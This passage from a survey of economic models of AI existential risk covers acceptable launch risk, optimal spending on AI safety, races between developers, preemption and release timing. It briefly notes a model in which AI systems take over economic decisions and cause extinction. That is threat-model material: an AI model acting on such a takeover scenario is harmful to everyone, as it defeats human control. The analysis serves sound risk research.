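Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If growth is 10% a year and the hazard is 1% a year, the planner should stop when v reaches 10.

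How long v takes to reach 10, where the planner stops, depends on γ. If γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years and a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when people are just 57% richer, after 4.5 years and a 4% chance of extinction. If the hazard is 2% a year instead, the stopping point falls to 5. Since v is already 6 today, the planner should never start. Jones calls both hazards made up, and the answer is very sensitive to them when γ is 1.

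The value of life rises with wealth here for the same reason that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends more on safety. People will therefore disagree about the gamble, since a poor person gains more from growth than a rich person and should accept more risk to get it.

In a second version, AI poses a one-time risk at launch, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption becomes infinite at once, and in some cases the death rate also halves.

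| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for γ = 2 shows why longer lives matter much more than higher consumption. On the model's scale, expected welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth, so the planner can accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350, because when γ is above 1 there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a year of life. Combining 10% growth with a halved death rate raises welfare to 458, because people live longer.

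Placing more weight on the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves. Part of that increase arises because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling people's lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of people, the same equivalence that critics attacked in Bostrom's launch-date model.

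Jones seems to favour caution and Trammell and Aschenbrenner speed largely because they make different assumptions about what happens without AI. Jones assumes the world is safe if nobody launches. Suppose instead that the world faces Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard of 0.1% a year, and that a successful AI would end it. In Jones's model, ending this hazard is equivalent to a small fall in the death rate. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, it raises the highest acceptable launch risk from 4.9% to 9.6%. A low state risk can therefore roughly double that limit, though 10% is still far below some of the risks in Bostrom's table.

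### How much to spend on making AI safer

In both versions the planner can only accept the risk or refuse it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that somebody will build the AI and asked how much it is worth paying to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when they faced a death risk of about 0.3%.

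What people would pay to remove a risk is not yet what they should spend, because the money may achieve little. Jones writes the extinction risk after spending a share s of GDP as

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−as)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ (phi) is the fraction that money can remove, and a is how well the spending works. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, money can remove half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which by the formula lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%.

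These sums are very large for a fairly small reduction in risk, and the calculation counts only people now alive. Across many random combinations of parameters, the best share of GDP to spend averaged above 8%, and in most cases it was at least 1%. It was best to spend nothing when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline figures unchanged, this is the case if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk.

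Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of scenarios. "P(doom)" is an informal term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They consider AI systems that take over the main decisions in the economy, and they include cases in which extinction comes long after the takeover as well as immediately. A launch that seems to have gone well could therefore still end in extinction, whereas Jones's planner faces no further risk from AI once the launch succeeds.

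Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to lower the risk, and might refuse to develop transformative AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The possible gain outweighs extinction only if consumption can make life better without limit, as in Jones's calculation with γ near 1. Even then, the planner would pay heavily for safety. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment in safety research "alarming". The case for spending more than now is strong, but high willingness to pay does not show how much more, since that depends on what the research can achieve.

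### Does the argument for speed apply to AI?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns a balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects the hazard advances together, including vaccines and safety tools. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, presents this result and ends by warning that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, which does not follow from the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speeding up protective technologies while holding back dangerous ones may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything.

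A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version, objected that rushing towards a peak in risk makes little sense if the peak is high enough. If all the risk is state risk and the world must cross the peak anyway, a faster crossing is safer however high the peak is. But the objection holds if time spent before the peak can lower the peak. Suppose present technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and advanced AI would add 0.1 to X, roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe. Waiting a year adds 0.001 to X, so it lowers the total risk if a year of safety work removes more than 1% of the AI risk. That seems easy to achieve, although the calculation ignores everything else people lose by waiting.

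Gan applies the same test month by month to a laboratory that is rapidly automating AI research. A pause lowers total risk if

mA > w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is here the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current system running. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.119 from the total and adds only 0.002. By month 16 of the 18-month period, the current system is so dangerous, and so little of the hazard still lies ahead, that pausing makes things worse. The argument for moving quickly through dangerous levels thus applies to AI too, but mainly near the end.

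If AI risk is mostly transition risk with ζ equal to 1, slowing down helps only if people use the time to make the next step safer. Where there is also state risk, a slowdown that produces no safety knowledge does harm. When Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, stretching development from 18 to 30 months by limiting capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. But a year's pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. If ζ is above 1, catching up this quickly could add risk.

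Wealth helps only if money can buy safety in time. In Gan's scenario, raising safety's share of a laboratory's computing power from 5% to 100% makes safety research only about 2.7 times faster. Fudenberg and Koh go further and assume that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, so safety measures improve with time regardless of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and survival is impossible. Faster progress is fatal here because safety does not speed up with technology. AI may also speed up safety research, but this would weaken the objection only if the research sped up at least roughly in step with the dangers.

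The wealth effect also depends on somebody acting on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner may care little about the distant future, but it responds to risks as they grow and makes everyone comply. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reverse their result. In their main example the response builds up over decades, whereas the transition in Gan's scenario takes 18 months, which leaves governments little time to become richer and then more careful. Current spending does not suggest that governments are acting early. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work with other main purposes. Still, Jones finds that spending 1% of US GDP, or nearly $300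 billion a year, is justified in most cases for AI alone.

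## How much safety rivals give up when each chooses once

A company that spends another year on safety may lose the whole technology to a rival, so it has a reason to take less care than a planner with no rivals, who would only have to wait a year longer. In the simplest models of this problem, each rival chooses once how careful to be, without seeing the others' choices. The modeller then works out who wins and how likely a disaster is.

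### A race in which care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ (mu). The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome, because only the winner finishes building an AI.

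A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

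Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Both choose s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each time that turns a defeat into a victory, the team expects s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

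es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. With e and μ both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5.

With n teams, the 2 in the formula becomes n. The gain from cutting safety stays the same, but each team would have won only one time in n, so it bears less of the danger it adds. Teams therefore take less care as their number grows. They also take less care when enmity is greater, and more when μ is larger.

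### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Now suppose each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team rarely wins, so lower safety seldom hurts it, and it takes large risks for a chance of winning. With two teams, the equilibrium choice is s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. If e and μ are again 1, the weakest possible team takes no precautions and the strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the level both teams chose when neither knew its own capability. The more capable team always wins, but its average safety is a third, so the risk rises to 67%.

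If both teams know each other's capabilities, how careful they are depends on the gap in capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. The leader can therefore be more careful when its lead is larger, and neither team takes any precautions when they are tied.

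The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether it is safer for teams to keep their capabilities secret from each other or make them public depends on the other parameters. Under secrecy, a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, a reckless team can win if the top two teams are close in capability. Secrecy therefore tends to be safer when skill matters a lot, and openness can be safer when skill matters little and enmity is low.

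Secrecy can also reverse the effect of adding teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22% if all capabilities are public. If each team knows only its own capability, the same change cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

The percentages mean little on their own, because in this model a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The conditions in the safest column are also the hardest to bring about. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This is less true of companies that can compare each new system with the ones their rivals have released.

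### When luck can decide the race

The gloomy result for tied teams depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it for two states developing a dangerous technology. If state 1 has score k₁ and state 2 has score k₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

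where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

For two states that know they are equally capable, balancing gain against loss now gives s = 2/(em), again with a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, they choose complete safety if m is 2, but a safety level of only 0.44 if m is 5 and 0.11 if m is 20. So a close race can be safe, but it becomes dangerous when a small advantage is nearly certain to win it.

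Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In an example with strong enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge helps because a state that sees it is far behind stops taking desperate risks, while close rivals have little to gain from such risks. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

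The race for the atomic bomb fits this account. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the estimates narrowed and success looked more certain, the United States kept its work secret and spent heavily to speed it up. But the United States also entered the war during this period, which raised enmity, so the example cannot show how much of the change came from decisiveness.

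A second example is the race to build long-range missiles. In 1957 Soviet leaders boasted that their factories were turning out missiles in large numbers, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. American officials believed their country was behind, and it built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Unlike open information, an unproven boast can convince a rival that it is weak without showing that catching up is hopeless.

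In a variant of their model, the loser's precautions also matter, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Each state's precautions then slow only that state but benefit both. When enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and the winner's and loser's choices count equally, states that were already short of complete safety cut it by a further 45%. This variant seems closer to AI development than one in which only the winner ever runs a dangerous system.

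### When safer technology encourages more risk

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), making the technology safer can raise the total risk when rivals cut corners. Two states gain knowledge by chance over time, in three steps. At the third step, a state understands the technology fully and can use it without danger. Before that, it can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. At the second step, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. Unlike the rivals in the earlier models, these states choose again in every period until one of them wins or causes a disaster.

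In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a step ahead, and the weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version's chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses the technology until the laggard catches up or the leader masters it. If the laggard catches up first, both use the weaker version. The total chance of disaster in this equilibrium is about 4%.

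Suppose safety research cuts the danger of the most powerful version to 16%. When that danger is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both states to use the most powerful version immediately, so the total chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even if further research made the most powerful version as safe as the weaker one, the total would be about 5%, slightly more than before the research began. This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each one has become less dangerous.

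The comparison assumes that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, but they may not. If they would have used the dangerous version anyway, making it safer helps. Stafford and colleagues find that states are more likely to use the dangerous version when enmity is high. Partial safety improvements are therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who are holding back because they fear the technology.

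*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a smaller version of this effect when three laboratories each devote a fixed share of their computing power to capability research. As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and no laboratory changes speed, the risk falls to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising that share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Racing cancels about a quarter of the improvement, which is a reason to expect less from safety research but not to avoid it.

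Stafford and colleagues also find that narrowing the gap can make a race safer. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles on a version it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a tie is the most dangerous position because catching up brings no new knowledge of how to be safe. A very wide gap is fairly safe in both models. In the one by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard with little chance of success even if it cuts corners usually waits, while in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

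### Whether more competitors make things worse

In Gan's model, a laboratory slows down only if another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by more than a certain hurdle. With N laboratories, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The first term rises with N because each laboratory counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. The second rises because there are more rivals to take the prize from, even though the prize's share falls.

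With two laboratories, the hurdle is 5.0% a month and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 8.3% and 75%, and with four, 10.6% and 81%. If a common rule set one pace for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month and the chance of catastrophe 6%. If three laboratories chose separately but did not compete for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If they still competed but each counted all the danger it caused, it would be 33%. Competing for the prize and ignoring some of the danger reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the added risk between them.

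Gan assumed that three laboratories put half their computing power into capability research and then chose κ to produce that result, so these numbers do not explain why companies race as hard as they do. They are more useful for comparing industries of different sizes.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe if they succeed. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

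When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for the firm that does it. To see how this can happen, suppose, with made-up numbers, that winning is worth 10 if all goes well and that a catastrophe, which has a 30% chance of happening, leaves every firm at −30. The winner expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. A loser faces the same risk without the prize, so it expects −9. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at 0, but if somebody is going to build it, each would rather do it itself. Dziuda gives this explanation in a Harris School of Public Policy account (2026), which suggests it may be why some company leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions.

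Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached the opposite result about numbers. In that model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but there is an unknown limit, and if anyone exceeds it, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A developer's payoff is w if it wins, 0 if it loses and −1 in a catastrophe. Its chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to the power d, so d measures decisiveness. If the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the safest equilibrium with N developers has a catastrophe probability of

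P = (N − 1)dw/[(N − 1)dw + N² + Nw]

as long as the technology can be that dangerous at all. The next table sets w at 0.1, so that winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. When d is 3, a developer with 10% more strength than its only rival has odds of 1.3 to 1, and when d is 30 its odds are 17 to 1.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, d = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
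| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

The race is most dangerous with two developers, and each additional one makes it somewhat safer. The last column also shows that competition can make developers reckless even when they care far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning. The outcome could be worse than the table suggests, because everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium. Once one developer has dropped them, caution by the others no longer protects anybody.

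The models differ on the effect of adding rivals because they make different assumptions about how a developer's own recklessness affects it. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the rest endangers itself equally whether it has one rival or nine, but a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's low safety matters only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. In Gan's model, each laboratory contributes a smaller share of the total danger as the number of laboratories grows.

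Polborn's version fits a danger that all developers share, such as a level of capability beyond which nobody can control a system. If one developer can reach that level safely, so can the others. The version fits less well if each developer can have its own accident, because more developers then mean more chances of one. When Gan holds the danger from each laboratory fixed and adds more laboratories, up to five, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated. AI probably involves both kinds of danger, so the case for having fewer developers is plausible but far from certain.

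### Mergers, limits and promises

The two accounts of market structure have different implications for mergers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some conditions because firms devote less of their resources to speed when there are fewer of them. In Polborn's table, merging five developers into two would raise the risk from 4.5% to 6.7%, and only a merger into one would remove it. Neither calculation includes the harm a monopoly over such a powerful technology might do.

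The effect of limiting resources such as computing power also depends on the number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI. It also reduces the risk of catastrophe given success if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms then add safety as well as speed, but it increases that risk if there are more. A computing cap could therefore raise the risk in an industry of a few firms, although it would still delay AGI. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that the best answer might be to limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. To apply this advice, a government would have to know whether the industry was below the critical number, which depends on how firms value the prize and the catastrophe.

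Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each laboratory would keep whoever won. Otherwise, they speed up. The prize has to be more than three times as large with three laboratories, and more than eight times as large with four. Even when rivals slow down, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

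According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a publicly funded developer that puts safety first could reach AGI more safely itself, and its presence could encourage private firms to be more cautious. The benefit depends on the government continuing to put safety first. If officials started to treat the project as a way to beat another country, it would become one more competitor.

Other proposals reduce what a firm loses when a rival wins. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends joint projects, shared discoveries and trust between teams, all of which lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies an existing race model to these promises. It finds that promises made before a clear leader emerges can, in theory, produce complete safety and leave every firm better off. The gains are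 largest when the race is most dangerous. A firm that has already pulled ahead has less reason to sign.

Gan considers a more radical kind of sharing, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings. Nobody can then get ahead, and each laboratory's research moves the whole industry towards danger, so the laboratories slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Merely learning how capable a rival is, by contrast, can intensify a race. The scheme works only if laboratories publish everything, because private research would restore the incentive to hurry. Foreign competitors could also use the published findings.

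### Rivals who cannot respond

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the dangerous equilibrium gradually, with each cutting its safety a little in response to small cuts by the others. But teams that can observe and respond to small cuts could also match a rival's caution, or threaten to speed up if a rival does. The model leaves out such responses because each team chooses only once, and teams discover that a rival has broken a promise to be careful only after the race is over.

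The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* see each other's progress and choose repeatedly, but their decisions depend only on how much each side currently knows, so they treat a state that was reckless last year the same as one that held back. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, since each state can then make its caution depend on the other's. Their finding that openness can be dangerous concerns knowledge of capabilities before a single choice, so it is not an argument against letting rivals monitor whether the others have slowed down.

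## Why firms release early to get ahead of a rival

Preemption means acting earlier than one would like because a rival might act first. Economists studied it in ordinary industries long before they applied the idea to AI. The models in which rivals choose once how careful to be leave out timing, so they cannot be used to predict how long a firm will hold back a system it could already sell.

### How the fear of coming second moves the date

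*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) describes the basic trade-off. A firm that adopts a new technology first can profit at its rival's expense, but it may pay less to adopt if it waits. For an AI developer, the main benefit of waiting is a better system.

An example from Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a system's quality after t years of development is 1 − exp(−t), so that it improves quickly at first and then levels off near 1. Revenue is proportional to quality, and firms discount it at 10% a year. A firm without rivals chooses the date that maximises

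exp(−0.1t) × [1 − exp(−t)]

which is 2.40 years, when quality has reached 0.91 and is growing by only 10% a year.

Now add an identical rival, and suppose that whoever releases first keeps 70% of the market for good. If both waited until 2.40, each would have half the market, worth 0.358. But either could release a day earlier and take 70%, worth 0.501. The other firm, expecting this, would release a day before that, and so on. The date stops moving forward only when leading is worth no more than following. A follower has nobody left to preempt, so it waits until 2.40 and gets 30% of the market, worth 0.215. Leading is worth the same amount when

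0.7 × exp(−0.1t) × [1 − exp(−t)] = 0.215

which is after 0.38 years, when quality is only 0.32.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes the leader and the follower equally well off. It also showed that both firms can adopt late in equilibrium if the gain from preempting is small enough. The example rules out this late equilibrium because a one-day lead secures 70% of the market forever. A real one-day lead is surely worth much less, so 0.38 is best read as an extreme case.

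### When a catastrophe costs both sides the same

In an ordinary race, competition can at worst reduce firms' expected profit to zero, because a firm can always stay out and lose nothing. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, find that expected profit does fall to zero when equally placed firms compete for a prize that only one can win. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which staying out gives no protection, because a rival's failed system would ruin everyone.

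Two players, which could be states or companies, are ready to deploy AGI. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers leading if the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, which leaves

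(1 − 2S)πV > I

The severity of the catastrophe does not affect this condition, but it does affect whether deployment has a positive expected payoff. Suppose π is 90%, I is 10, D is 1,000 and the winner takes everything, so that S is 0. Leading beats following once V is above 11, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is above 122. If V is 50, the leader expects −65 and the follower −100, so each would rather lead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D were ten times as large, the lower threshold would stay at 11 and the upper one would rise to 1,122. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a crowded industry in which firms race for a similar reason.

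In Tan's continuous-time game, the prize fluctuates randomly and safety research raises π while the players wait. But the condition for deploying compares the two payoffs at a single moment, so neither process affects the cancellation. The payoffs cancel because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally safe system. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys, which is worth 0 to both.

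Suppose a player instead thinks that its rival will deploy with probability p, and that it can beat the rival by deploying now. In the example, waiting is then worth −100p and deploying is worth −65, so deploying is better only if p is above 65%. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, p has to be above 96.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter deployment, as long as the rival might hold back. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger is large enough, and replies that it describes the time before a race begins, whereas in Tan's case the rival is already accelerating. The distinction is coherent, but it means that Tan's result comes more from an assumption about the rival than from anything about catastrophes. That assumption is least convincing in games where rivals can observe a slowdown and respond to it.

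The assumption of equal safety matters too. If a player thinks its own system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, its advantage from leading, with S at 0, is

π₁V − I + (π₁ − π₂)D

The possible catastrophe again affects the decision, and it now encourages deployment by any player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. With π₁ at 90% and π₂ at 85%, the last term is worth 50, enough to justify deploying a system with no commercial value. Tan cites statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who each lead an AI company, as examples of this reasoning. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at most one of them can be right. If the same player instead thought its rival's system was 95% safe, it would prefer to wait when V is 50.

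Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race by itself, because it would mainly make people expect a larger D. An accident might also lower estimates of π, but in the example π would have to fall below 20% for waiting to be better. An accident could have more effect if it convinced each side that the other would now hold back, a possibility the model does not include.

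To restore the deterrent, Tan proposes a penalty that only the leader pays. A planner who counts both players' losses would deploy only if V were above 233. A penalty that the leader pays only when its system fails would have to be 2D, or 2,000, to produce the same threshold. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help.

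The required sum may be lower than this suggests. Since no court could collect after a catastrophe, under the proposal the leader would deposit the money beforehand and lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate, whether or not the system failed. A guaranteed loss of 200 would match the planner's threshold, and any guaranteed loss above 35 would make waiting better when V is 50. The other remedy is to share the prize. Guaranteeing the follower 48% of it would also raise the threshold to 233, because a player would then gain very little by leading.

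### When firms can test, or let a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models accidents that firms survive and learn from, unlike Tan's game, where nobody learns from a failed deployment. Each of two firms has a system that is unsafe with probability u, and can release it in period 1 or wait until period 2. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes an accident that costs its seller 1 in liability, and the seller then withdraws it, which stops the harm. Firms that release together split the market, the profits and the liability equally. If one firm releases a safe system first and the other enters later, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half.

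A firm that waits spends period 1 testing. The tests can miss an unsafe system but never reject a safe one. If its rival releases, the firm also sees the outcome, which is evidence about its own system when the two are similar. Choi and colleagues expect similarity because many AI products are built on the same few underlying models and may inherit the same faults. They represent it as a correlation between the two risks, from 0 for independent systems to 1 for systems that are either both safe or both unsafe. Their main benchmark is the choice that would maximise the firms' combined profit.

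Suppose u is 55%, k is 80% and the tests are perfect. A release in period 1 loses 0.10 on average during that period (0.45 − 0.55) and reveals nothing that a test would not, so the firms earn most if both wait. But a firm that releases early while its rival waits will have 80% of the market instead of 50% if both systems turn out to be safe. With identical risks this happens 45% of the time, so the advantage is worth 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135, more than the 0.10 it costs. With independent risks, both systems are safe only 20% of the time, and the advantage is worth 0.061. The model's formulas give each firm these total profits:

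| | Both wait | Both release early | Releases early alone | Waits while rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical risks | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.090 |
| Independent risks | 0.349 | 0.299 | 0.310 | 0.288 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms release early. The second is a stag hunt, so they may both wait or both release. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in the second case to the fear of missing out. A firm that joins its rival in an early release bears only half of the expected loss (0.05 instead of 0.10). That half is less than the market share it would lose by waiting. Assurance that the other firm will wait could solve the problem only in the second row.

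Similar technology makes the race worse here because first-mover advantage matters only if both products survive. When the risks are independent, a firm that waits has a fair chance of getting the whole market because its rival's system has failed.

If the tests are imperfect, an early release has a real benefit, since it settles whether the system is safe. Choi and colleagues then find three regimes as the chance of an unsafe system rises. With k at 80%, they are:

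| Chance that a system is unsafe | Effect of competition |
|---|---|
| 50% to 62% | Firms may release too early |
| 62% to 73% | Firms may release too little |
| Above 73% | None, since neither firm releases in period 1 and doing so would not raise their combined profit |

Below 50%, an immediate release is profitable on average, and both firms release early with or without competition. Whether the distortion appears in the first two regimes depends on how good the tests are and how similar the systems are. The table also assumes that when there are two equilibria, the firms settle on the more profitable one. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause early release in the middle regime too. A smaller first-mover advantage shortens the first regime, which ends at 55% when k is 60%.

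These percentages are high because Choi and colleagues set the liability equal to one period's profit. If an accident cost nine times one period's profit, an immediate release would lose money on average at any accident risk above 10%.

Firms release too little in the middle regime because each would rather wait and learn from the other's release. Suppose the risks are identical, u and k are both 60%, and the tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems. If both firms release early, each expects a payoff of 0.10. If only one does, the other expects 0.16, because it learns whether its own system is safe without releasing it. The firm that releases alone expects only 0.04, less than the 0.069 each gets when both wait. So neither releases, although both would do better if both did.

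This free-riding is a failure from the firms' point of view but may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that when an accident does enough harm to society, and the two periods count equally, the best outcome is for neither firm to release in period 1, so free-riding protects the public. Early release is still harmful for both the firms and the public.

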